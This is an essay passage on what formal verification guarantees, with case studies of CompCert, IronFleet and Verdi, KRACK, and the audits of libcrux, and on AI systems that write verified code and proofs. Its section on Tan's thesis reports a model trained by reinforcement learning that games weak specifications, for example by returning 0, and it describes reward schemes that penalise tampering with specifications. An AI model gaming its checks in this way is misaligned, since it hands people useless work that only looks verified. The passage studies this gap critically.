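- about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel
- about 1,200 lines of boot code, which bring the kernel to its starting state
- hardware that works as the formal model describes, and correct management of its caches
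- devices, such as some network cards, that can write to memory directly but never overwrite the kernel
- a complete set of conditions for the kernel's own use of virtual memory, which people drew up without a machine to check that they had missed nothing
- for the proof that secrets do not leak, a model that includes every channel through which they could

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their model leaves out timing, so one program might still learn something about another by measuring how long the kernel takes to respond.

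The list of assumptions used to be longer, because the original proof, reported in *seL4*, also depended on the C compiler being correct. On some processors, an automatic tool now proves that the machine code matches the C, so it would expose a compiler error like the one that broke the PL/I search loop. Publishing such a list also guards against the exaggerated claims that Cohn criticised in her work on VIPER.

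Gerwin Klein told Paulson what the developers still test, and his list largely matches these gaps. The main exception is that they also test whether the interface is what people intended. According to seL4's own website, users may expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

CompCert, Xavier Leroy's verified compiler, translates a large subset of C into machine code that is proved to behave as the C program does. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the proof is divided into lemmas showing that each successive compiler pass preserves the program's visible behaviour. The compiler and proof together are roughly 150,000 lines long.

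A compiler's specification is unusually close to its users' intent, because they want the compiled program to match the source. But someone still has to define formally what C programs mean and what each processor instruction does, and CompCert's correctness theorem assumes that both definitions are right. In 2011, the theorem covered only the part of CompCert that ran after an unverified front end had read and simplified the program.

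That year Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, reported on three years of testing compilers with random programs. Their tool, Csmith, generates a C program, which several compilers then translate. Each translated program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If one compiler's program prints a different number from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. The testers don't need to know the right answer in advance, but the method only works if the program has a single right answer. The C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and if a program does any of these, the compiler may produce any result. Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code are there to avoid generating such programs.

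Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated another.

In CompCert they found six mistranslations with the same kind of cause. One concerned the expression −1 <= (1 && x). The part in brackets is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the answer should be 1 (true). CompCert's code returned 0, as it would if the machine treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. All six faults were in the unproved front end, and the proved part then correctly translated the faulty program it received.

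Two more bugs came from CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. For a function that needed a lot of memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit field can hold nothing below −32,768. The formal description omitted this limit because CompCert's developers expected the assembler, the program that turns instructions into bits, to reject numbers that did not fit. It did, so nobody got a wrong program without warning. This is a small example of Fetzer's gap, though the missing fact was one that a processor manual would state, and the developers could correct the description.

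Yang and colleagues found no errors in the proved middle of CompCert, where most optimisation takes place. They had designed Csmith to test this part of a compiler, and it had found many errors there in other compilers. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found no wrong code in the version then under development. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so it could have missed errors involving them. GCC and LLVM also attempt many more optimisations than CompCert and so have more to get wrong, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Csmith found errors in every other compiler tested. John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later pointed out that confidence in CompCert also depends on whether somebody has described C and the processor correctly.

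### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system stores data on several computers so that it can keep running when one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are hard to implement. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet (34,000 lines), Verdi (54,000) and Chapar (20,000), whose developers had proved such protocols correct. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, then tested the systems with tools that dropped or duplicated messages, interrupted writes to disk and returned errors from the operating system.

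"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the interface between the verified code and the operating system, three in the verification tools and two in specifications. The researchers searched specifically for protocol mistakes for more than eight months and found none.

Most of the interface bugs are easy to understand. After every 1,000 events, Verdi saved a snapshot of its data, but it emptied the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk. A crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message once, while its unproved code used a method of sending that allows duplicates. The effect was this:

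1. One user stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
2. A second user reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another key.
3. The network delivers the first user's first message again, and a server stores "NA" once more.
4. A third user reads "Reply" but, looking for what it replies to, finds "NA".

Chapar's theorem is that nobody can see an effect without its cause. The theorem did not hold for the running program, because the proof assumed a network that behaved differently from the one the program used.

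One crash occurred in code generated from a verified program. When a Verdi server had to help another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function that built the list of missing entries overflowed the stack. The proof did not cover memory use. Fonseca and colleagues classify this as an interface bug, but for a reader of the proof it is a false assumption about the environment.

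The tool bugs were worse in principle, though none of them damaged a running server. IronFleet's build program stopped reading the verifier's output after the line that reported the number of errors, so it missed the later message saying that the prover had crashed. After a crash, it accepted any program, even one asserting that false is true. The team discovered this because IronFleet's distribution combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, which made the prover crash every time. The software that reasons about proofs was not at fault, but a few lines of careless text-matching had produced the "verified" result that users depend on. Ethereum Foundation staff point to a different risk in Lean, another proof system, where an error in the part that translates a user's statement could lead the trusted core to check a valid proof of some other statement.

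Both specification bugs let through programs that people would not want. In one of Chapar's examples, the program checked that a post read "Uploaded" and then asserted that the post was not empty, an assertion that can never fail. The author had meant to assert that the accompanying photo was not empty.

The other case concerned repeated requests. If a client hears nothing, it sends its request again, and the server should recognise the copy and not carry out the request twice. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but did not call it a bug. They had known about the omission and thought that the application using their library could handle repeats. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally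 rely on the library to do so.

The team built a tool to find such omissions. It disables random pieces of a program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be too weak. This automates the "absurd program test" of Gerhart and Yelowitz, starting from the existing program. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing requirement.

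Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They attributed the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, because a proved component can break a proved property only if a bug in the code coincides with a bug in the specification or the verifier that hides it. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected to comparing the protocol bugs as well. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of money and effort. Fonseca and colleagues had not tried to answer that question, but the absence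 of protocol bugs is still good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover.

### A key that could be installed twice

Wi-Fi networks that use WPA2 begin each connection with a four-message handshake. The client and the access point each confirm that the other knows the password, and they agree on a fresh key. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues published a proof that the handshake keeps this key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to read traffic protected by the handshake anyway, using a key reinstallation attack they called KRACK.

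1. When the client receives the third message, it installs the key, sends the fourth message and starts to send encrypted data. It numbers its packets, and encrypts each one with a stream of bits that depends on the key and the packet's number.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point, having heard nothing, sends the third message again.
3. The client installs the same key a second time and starts numbering its packets from the beginning again.
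4. New packets now use the same streams of bits as earlier ones.

Encryption flips a bit of the data wherever the stream has a 1. If the data are 1010 and the stream is 0110, the encrypted packet is 1100. A second packet, 0011, becomes 0101 with the same stream. An attacker who compares the two encrypted packets sees that they differ in the first and last bits. The original packets differ in the same places, because the stream flipped the same bits in both. If he can guess that the first packet was 1010, he can flip its first and last bits to get the second, 0011.

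The attacker never learned the key and never impersonated anybody, so both parts of the theorem held throughout. But the proof included no requirement about installing the key. It needed to require that a client never use the same key with the same packet number twice, which the model could not express because it ended when the two sides had agreed on a key. London's proof about the text-formatting program had a similar gap, since it showed that words came out properly but not that all of them came out. People wanted the handshake in order to keep traffic private, and a secret key does that only if the client also uses it safely. Suppliers fixed their clients by preventing them from reinstalling a key already in use.

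### Audits of verified cryptography

Cryptographic libraries are now among the most widely used verified programs. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) describes HACL\*, a library he helped build, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. It consists of 135,000 lines that a tool generates from 245,000 lines of verified source, plus 1,800 lines of supporting C that have no proof. In nine years, he writes, the developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change the code and proofs. More often, users reported bugs in the unproved C, for example in code that puts bytes in the order a particular processor expects.

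Bhargavan is chief research scientist at Cryspen, which develops a newer library called libcrux. Early in 2026, Nadim Kobeissi, whose firm Symbolic Software audits cryptographic code, published several vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Bhargavan replied on 12 February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The same day, Symbolic Software published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which describes three such bugs and refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.

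The first error was in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to a few bits and later expands them again. To expand a number x of d bits, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2 to the power d, and rounds to the nearest whole number. Whole-number division rounds down, so the program adds half the divisor before dividing. The specification instead added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs in the shortening step. With d = 1 and x = 1, the standard gives (3,329 + 1) / 2 = 1,665, but the specification gave 2,496.

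Symbolic Software claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for each of the five values of d it lists. That is true for four of them. When d is 11, the two constants differ by 640 and the divisor is 2,048, so the formulas disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs. For example, both turn 0 into 0.

The second bug was also in the specification, which added two polynomials written in different forms without first converting them to the same form. The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit into one bit. According to Symbolic Software, the running program was right in both places where the specification was wrong.

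A correct program cannot be proved to meet a specification that is wrong in this way, so the verifier should have reported an error. It did not, because the developers' build instructions configured it to accept the relevant modules without checking their proofs. It accepted the false lemma for the same reason. Nobody could have completed the proofs, and trying to do so would have exposed both errors, contrary to Symbolic Software's claim that completed proofs would only have shown the program correct against the wrong definition.

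Bhargavan's statement is therefore defensible if "verified code" means code whose proof a machine has checked. But Symbolic Software reports that Cryspen's table listed these modules as fully verified, and a customer who read the table would have believed it. Both men had something to gain from their version of events, and no checked proof failed in either version.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a longer account finished in June, counts 13 vulnerabilities in the two libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine put bytes in the wrong order on some machines and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another let a counter run past its maximum and return to zero, so the program encrypted different messages with the same key and number, as in KRACK. The fourth fault in specifications and proofs was a wrong definition of multiplication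 in ML-DSA, a method for digital signatures. That definition was an axiom in proofs about one version of the code.

Kobeissi compared the libraries to Amazon's verified cryptography and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how well they documented what the proofs covered and in whether they automatically reran the proofs after each code change. In *Verification Facade* (2026), he examined the tool that translates Cryspen's programs for the prover and reported several kinds of mismatch between the program and the translation. When the translation is wrong, as when CompCert's unproved front end makes a mistake, the theorem is about a different program from the one people run.

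Other recent work suggests that specifications cause more trouble than proved code does. *Vero* (2026), a set of tasks for testing whether AI systems can build verified software, includes an audit of its own specifications. The auditors proved that no program could meet some of them, that others contradicted each other, and that others were false of the reference solution. They confirmed 38 defective specifications, all in nine of the 43 tasks. One group of specifications allowed any way of comparing two keys, without requiring the comparisons to be consistent. Some of these faults may have arisen when people adapted existing projects for the test, so the figure is a poor guide to verified software in use. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that reviewers of its specifications also found errors in the published standards they were based on.

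Verification has also exposed ordinary bugs before users encountered them. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that work on proving parts of Microsoft's SymCrypt library revealed a routine that could overwrite some of its own output if a call began partway through an eight-byte block. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing outputs with another program. But a large effort to prove parts of the Rust language's standard library has found no new memory-safety flaws. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reads this as a sign that the library's earlier testing was good. The effort did find errors in the documentation, including comments that gave the wrong conditions for safe use.

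The blogger bshastry recently compared the running code of five ML-KEM implementations, including the verified library libcrux, in about 181 million calls and found no disagreement. As bshastry points out, the libraries would also agree if their developers had all misread the standard in the same way. The test also didn't cover formal specifications, so it could not have found the wrong rounding constant.

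### Where the faults lay

The table sorts the faults by location. It moves Verdi's memory exhaustion from the interface to the environment assumptions, and lists the false lemma under tools because the build instructions let it through. It omits a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not assign to any part of the compiler. None of these studies examined seL4 for faults.

| System and who reported the faults | Proved code | Specification | Environment assumption | Tool | Unproved part |
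|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| IronFleet, Verdi, Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| WPA2 handshake (Vanhoef and Piessens) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HACL\* (Bhargavan) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | several, not counted |
| libcrux and hpke-rs (Kobeissi) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Excluding the uncounted bugs in HACL\*, the total is 40 faults, of which 25 were in unproved parts and eight in specifications. None of the 40 involved proved code violating the specification that a checked proof had connected it to. A valid proof should ensure this, so the first column mostly confirms that the checkers work.

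The other columns are weaker evidence of how common each kind of fault is, because people look for faults where they expect them and with the tools they have. Csmith can find a wrong translation but not an error in the specification of what a compiler should do. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and warned that they might have missed faults elsewhere, and their sample was small, with 16 bugs in three prototypes. Auditors who find nothing may not publish. Bhargavan was reporting on his own project from memory. The categories also overlap, since a fault in an unproved part always makes some assumption of the proof false.

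These counts are most likely to miss errors of intent. None of the studies asked a system's users whether its specification described what they wanted. The closest any of them came was the dispute over repeated requests in IronFleet, which the table counts as a bug because the people who found it considered it one. Hill's 1979 claim that users invariably notice specification errors very quickly is probably true of a payroll, but not of every system. People used WPA2 every day for 12 years after He's proof without noticing that a key could be installed twice, because their connections worked.

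## When AI systems write the program and the proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis based much of their 1979 case against program verification on the labour it required. People had to write the proofs, nobody wanted to read them, and a small change to the program could invalidate one. These objections are much weaker if a computer can write a new proof whenever somebody changes the program. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have recently become good at this. But even if a proof takes little work, somebody still has to turn the requirement into a specification, and the program still has to run on a physical machine.

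### How often the models succeed

Researchers mostly test the models in three languages. In Dafny, the author adds preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants to a program, and an automatic solver tries to complete the proof. Verus does the same for programs in Rust. In Lean, the author usually has to supply more of the proof's steps but has more control over the proof.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications for *A benchmark for vericoding*. "Vericoding" is their word for writing a program and its proof from a specification. They gave tasks to nine models, showed them any error messages, and usually allowed five attempts. In Dafny, 82 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean.

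Bursuc and colleagues then inspected a random sample of the successes. Roughly 9 per cent relied on specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent on poor translations of specifications from other languages. They remarked that these were still valid tasks, "just different tasks than originally intended". That is a fair view when testing proving ability, but a customer wants the program originally intended.

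Adding a description in ordinary language to the formal specification made no significant difference to the success rate on one group of tasks. An attempt counted as a success whenever the proof went through, so a model gained nothing by using the description to fill a gap in the specification. The result therefore doesn't show that the specifications already contained everything in the descriptions.

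*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately on writing code, specifications and proofs for 189 small problems in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent, a good specification for 52.3 per cent and a valid proof for 4.9 per cent. When o3 had to do the whole job, it succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time. That test required a proof against a specification that people had checked, not the model's own, because a model could otherwise write a specification that merely repeated its code, which would make the proof trivial.

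Later work on another set of problems shows that those figures are out of date. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 161 problems in Lean, each with a hidden reference specification. A model has to write its own specification from a description and prove it equivalent to the hidden one. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the hidden specification. The best systems in the original trials completed one of the 161 problems. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested three newer systems that could search Lean's library and revise their work, and the best completed 59.

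| Test | Specification agrees with the reference | Code passes tests | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, best single model in each language (Bursuc and colleagues) | supplied to the model | no separate score | 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus, 18% in Lean |
| VERINA, o3 (Ye and colleagues) | 52.3% | 72.6% | 4.9% |
| CLEVER, best results in the original trials (Sosso and colleagues) | 1.9% | no separate score | 8.7% |
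| CLEVER, best results in 2026 (Sosso and colleagues) | 41.6% | no separate score | 65.2% |

The newer systems also had more time than the original ten-minute limit, so the improvement on CLEVER is not all due to better models.

### When the reference is wrong

Sosso and colleagues investigated why the newer systems still failed on so many specifications. They concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. They sent every finding to the CLEVER team, who accepted them all. People had written these specifications by hand and curated them for quality, and each described a problem small enough to solve with a single function.

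Forty-eight of the 80 contained mistakes in using Lean. The most common was writing "and" instead of "if … then". Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list if the list is not empty. With "and", the specification requires that the list is not empty and that the result is its largest number. No program can satisfy this when given an empty list. In 21 other cases, the main problem was a misreading of the description.

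Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications. For 34 of them, the system based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. Comparing the reference with a specification that a model had written separately exposed far more. This supports De Millo and colleagues' point about independence, though they were concerned with keeping the specification independent of the program.

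In another 13 problems, the two specifications differed, but both were defensible readings of the description. A proof that they are not equivalent shows that the customer has a choice to make, but not which specification to choose.

Even a proof that two specifications are equivalent can be worthless. CLEVER counts them as equivalent if every program that meets one also meets the other. If no program can meet either, they count as equivalent whatever else they contain. Sosso and colleagues found two such cases.

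With the faulty references set aside and each system working from its own specification, the best system completed 151 of 157 feasible problems. This figure is less reliable than the 59 because the systems judged the validity of their own specifications. The researchers inspected the leading system's work and found its arguments sound. But two models can agree on a wrong reading of a problem because they learned from similar text, just as two programmers from the same office may share a wrong assumption.

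### Programs that do nothing useful

A programmer given a weak specification often writes a sensible program anyway, because he knows things about the job that nobody wrote down, as Naur observed. A search for any program with a valid proof doesn't favor the sensible one in this way, so it may stop at something like the sorting program that returns only zeros.

Tan's (2026) MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, documents this happening. Tan trained a small language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. A program earned 1 if Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it compiled but failed verification, and 0 otherwise. The reward was also 0 if the model changed the preconditions or postconditions, or told Dafny to assume what it should have proved.

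During training, the average reward on tasks held back for testing rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Tan then read the programs for five of these tasks. One task was about packing cowbells, and its only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. The model's program was:

```
result := 0;
```

Such a program is correct but useless. The training method helps to explain why the model would settle on programs like this. The model wrote eight programs for each task, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Suppose seven of the eight are genuine attempts that compile but cannot be proved, and the eighth can be proved but only returns 0. The average score is then 0.21, so training makes the program that returns 0 more likely and the genuine attempts less likely. The prompt described the task in ordinary language, but the reward didn't depend on whether the program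 followed that description.

Tan calls this "specification hacking" and applies the term to a second case. The specification for a task about farmland contained a function that calculated the required area, and the model's program called that function. This is a poor exercise for a model that is supposed to learn programming, but the program gives the right answer, so unlike the cowbell program, it doesn't show a gap between specification and intent.

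To remove weak specifications, Tan had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks on how faithful each specification was to its description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. Tan kept 1,149 of them. On these, training with up to four attempts at each task raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The drop from the earlier scores doesn't measure how many of the first successes were empty, because the filter also removed easy tasks. The new results also depend on Claude's judgement of which specifications were faithful.

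Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, guarded more elaborately against tampering. Their scoring gives partial credit for the parts of a proof that succeed, and checks each submission for changes to the specification and for unproved assumptions:

- a complete proof with the specification intact scores between 2 and 3
- an honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1
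- a program that verifies only because the model altered the specification scores between −1 and 0
- a program that relies on a forbidden assumption scores −2 or less

After this training, a model wrote verified programs for 93.5 per cent of held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1 per cent. But the program that returns 0 for the cowbells would earn a top score, since it leaves the specification alone and has a complete proof. The checks protect the supplied specification from changes but don't test whether it is a good one.

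Ma and colleagues also used tasks based on repairs to real Python projects. For each repair, the model had to write and prove a small Python program that captured the behaviour the project needed, but the proof did not cover the project's code. After training, the model succeeded on all the held-out tasks. When it also had to repair the project itself, 72.5 per cent of its repairs passed the project's tests, up from 59.6 per cent.

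Trivial answers are even easier to find if the model writes the specification too. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications for existing code, and gives no reward for a specification as empty as "ensures true". Without that rule, an empty specification that Dafny accepts could score higher than an informative one whose proof fails, and the model might learn to write empty ones.

### Tests as a substitute for intent

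Researchers who want to catch less obvious gaps need some record of what people intended. Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research has worked on this for several years. A computer can check a program against a specification, but Lahiri wrote in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) that no algorithm can ensure the specification matches what the user had in mind.

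His substitute is a set of tests, each an input with the output that the user would want. A good specification should accept every one of these outputs. It should also reject wrong outputs, so the computer changes each correct output a little and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. Earlier work had used deliberately faulty versions of whole programs for the second step. Changing outputs is simpler, and people can do it before anybody has written the program. (Lahiri calls the first property soundness and the second completeness, while Ye and colleagues use the two words the other way round.)

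*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives an example in which this method found a flaw that expert reviewers had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements common to two lists. It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and forbade repetitions. The reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. If the right answer is [2,3], removing the 3 gives [2], which the specification accepts, so the test reveals the gap. The corrected specification also requires every element found in both lists to occur in the result.

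A specification's score depends on which changes somebody chooses to make to the test's output. Suppose a sorting specification requires only that the output be in order, and a test turns (3,1,2) into (1,2,3). Swapping two numbers in the output can produce (2,1,3), (3,2,1) and (1,3,2). None of these is in order, so the specification rejects them all and gets a perfect score. Changing the last number to 4 instead produces (1,2,4), which the specification wrongly accepts. Lahiri recognised this problem and wrote that the altered outputs should resemble natural mistakes.

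Someone also has to supply the correct expected outputs for the tests. "Remove duplicates" could mean turning [1,2,3,2,4] into [1,2,3,4] or, if the user wants every repeated number gone, into [1,3,4]. A model that writes a test from the same words may use the wrong output, and the test will then accept a specification with the same mistake. Lahiri accepts that only the user can settle which output is correct, so he proposes asking the user.

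His group's system TiCoder has a model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they give different outputs, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. It might ask, for example, whether the common elements of [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should be [2,2]. A user who answers no makes clear that the result should not repeat elements. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about AI-written code rose from 40 to 84 per cent.

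This is much like showing the librarian a case her rules allow and asking whether she likes it. It works well because the user only has to recognise a wrong answer. But if all the candidates agree, the system has nothing to ask the user about. For example, if a driver works nine hours on the night the clocks go back and every candidate pays for eight, the user won't be asked about the missing hour.

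Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from a few tests to specifications written in special-purpose languages and complete enough for a computer to generate the program from them. Turner's complaint that a specification is just another program is close to the truth for these complete specifications. People may still find such a specification easier to read than ordinary code, but there is no separate program to compare it with.

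### A verified file compressor

Making proofs easier to produce does not help with Fetzer's gap either. A presentation by Lean (2026) describes how an AI system converted zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data, into Lean, passed the library's tests and proved the result correct. The presentation displays the theorem that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data, provided that the data fit within the limit set for the output.

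A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy that theorem. The theorem doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller than the original or readable by other software. The tests help rule out such programs, so here they cover part of the intent that the theorem leaves out.

In April 2026, a blogger tried to break the new version by running it on huge numbers of unusual inputs. His post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. According to a passage quoted on the weblog jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application's own code, and both bugs he found lay outside what the proofs covered. AI had made the proof easier to produce, but the faults were in the same places as in the verified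 systems that people had built by hand.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to use proofs to control what AI systems themselves do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, based on three things:

- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings
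- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes

Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a drug. The world model describes how fast the patient's body clears the drug, and the safety specification requires the amount in the blood to stay below a limit. The verifier might then show that the chance of exceeding the limit is at most one in a million. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model corresponds to W and the safety specification is one of the requirements, R. The proof therefore covers more than an ordinary program proof, which ends at the signals the computer sends to the pump.

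Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 objection applies here too, because nobody has proved that the model fits the world. If the model has a one in a hundred chance of omitting something important, such as another medicine the patient takes, the proof shows only that the overall risk is not much more than one in a hundred. Making the figure in the verifier's guarantee a thousand times smaller would hardly change that limit.

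Dalrymple and colleagues accounted for part of the problem. They asked only for a model of the world detailed enough for the safety specification and the setting in which people will use the system. It should include every possible effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. They also allowed the use of several models at once. The model of the pump could, for example, cover every rate at which a patient might clear the drug, not just the average.

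That is a sound way to deal with uncertainty somebody has noticed, but a dose that is safe for the slowest patient may be too small to help most of the others, and if the model allows for everything, no useful pump will pass. It also doesn't help with uncertainty nobody has noticed. The designers of the early-warning radar could have allowed for echoes from the moon if they had thought of them.

A later proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), would have AI systems learn the model themselves. A system would improve its predictions as it acts, while building a simplified symbolic version of the model that a verifier can reason about. Researchers can already measure the error of some simplified models of this kind. Such a system might discover facts that no designer would have written down. But if it learns only from nights when the moon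 is out of sight, its model may be wrong about the moon even though the measured error is small.

The safety specification, like any other, can be met by a system that doesn't do what people intended. A pump that never gives any drug keeps the amount in the blood below the limit, so a search for a provably safe pump could return that one. Doctors would notice this at once, but they might not notice a system that meets the limit on this drug by giving more of another, if nobody had thought to set a limit for both.

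### Proofs that mathematicians have not read

Mathematicians now face the questions that De Millo and colleagues asked about programs. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read the whole proof, but the theorem is easy to read: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anyone who trusts Lean only has to check that the formal statement matches this theorem.

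They also have to check what the proof assumes. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof, a few lines long, that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept. The proof used a function that extracts part of a string of characters. When given an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Together, the two results imply that an empty string is not empty, and one can prove anything from a contradiction.

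The false proof made Lean accept a result from compiled code on trust, and the fault was outside the small core of Lean that checks proofs. Lean's developers fixed it within five days. A command that lists a proof's assumptions revealed the reliance on compiled code. Readers can therefore skip the millions of lines in a machine-checked proof, but they still need to read the statement and the list of assumptions.

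Most research theorems are harder to state than Fermat's. To formalise a recent result of Peter Scholze's in Lean, Tan notes, a team of experts spent a month translating just the statement of the key theorem. Small conventions can change a statement's meaning. Lean's natural numbers include no negative numbers, so 2 − 3 is 0. Somebody who formalises a + b = c as c − a = b has therefore written a weaker statement, which is true when a is 3, b is 0 and c is 2, even though 3 + 0 is not 2.

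On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results in the remaining 719 had a Lean version, and OpenAI planned to add more.

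For the other 58 per cent, readers have to check the argument themselves, as they did with Kempe's proof about colouring maps. A Lean proof removes most of that work, but somebody still has to compare the Lean theorem with the claim in the manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the revisions concerned statements and hypotheses as well as proofs. If a manuscript omits a hypothesis that its Lean version includes, the Lean proof is valid but does not prove the manuscript's broader claim.

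OpenAI had consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the work. The group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company did not name the model and, according to *Scientific American*, did not publish the prompts. The group has not endorsed the findings.

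For an earlier and smaller release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said that its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. This does not replace the social process described in 1979. With hundreds of manuscripts arriving on one day, mathematicians will have to choose which ones to read. Some also doubt that the AI-written solutions are clear enough for others to build on.
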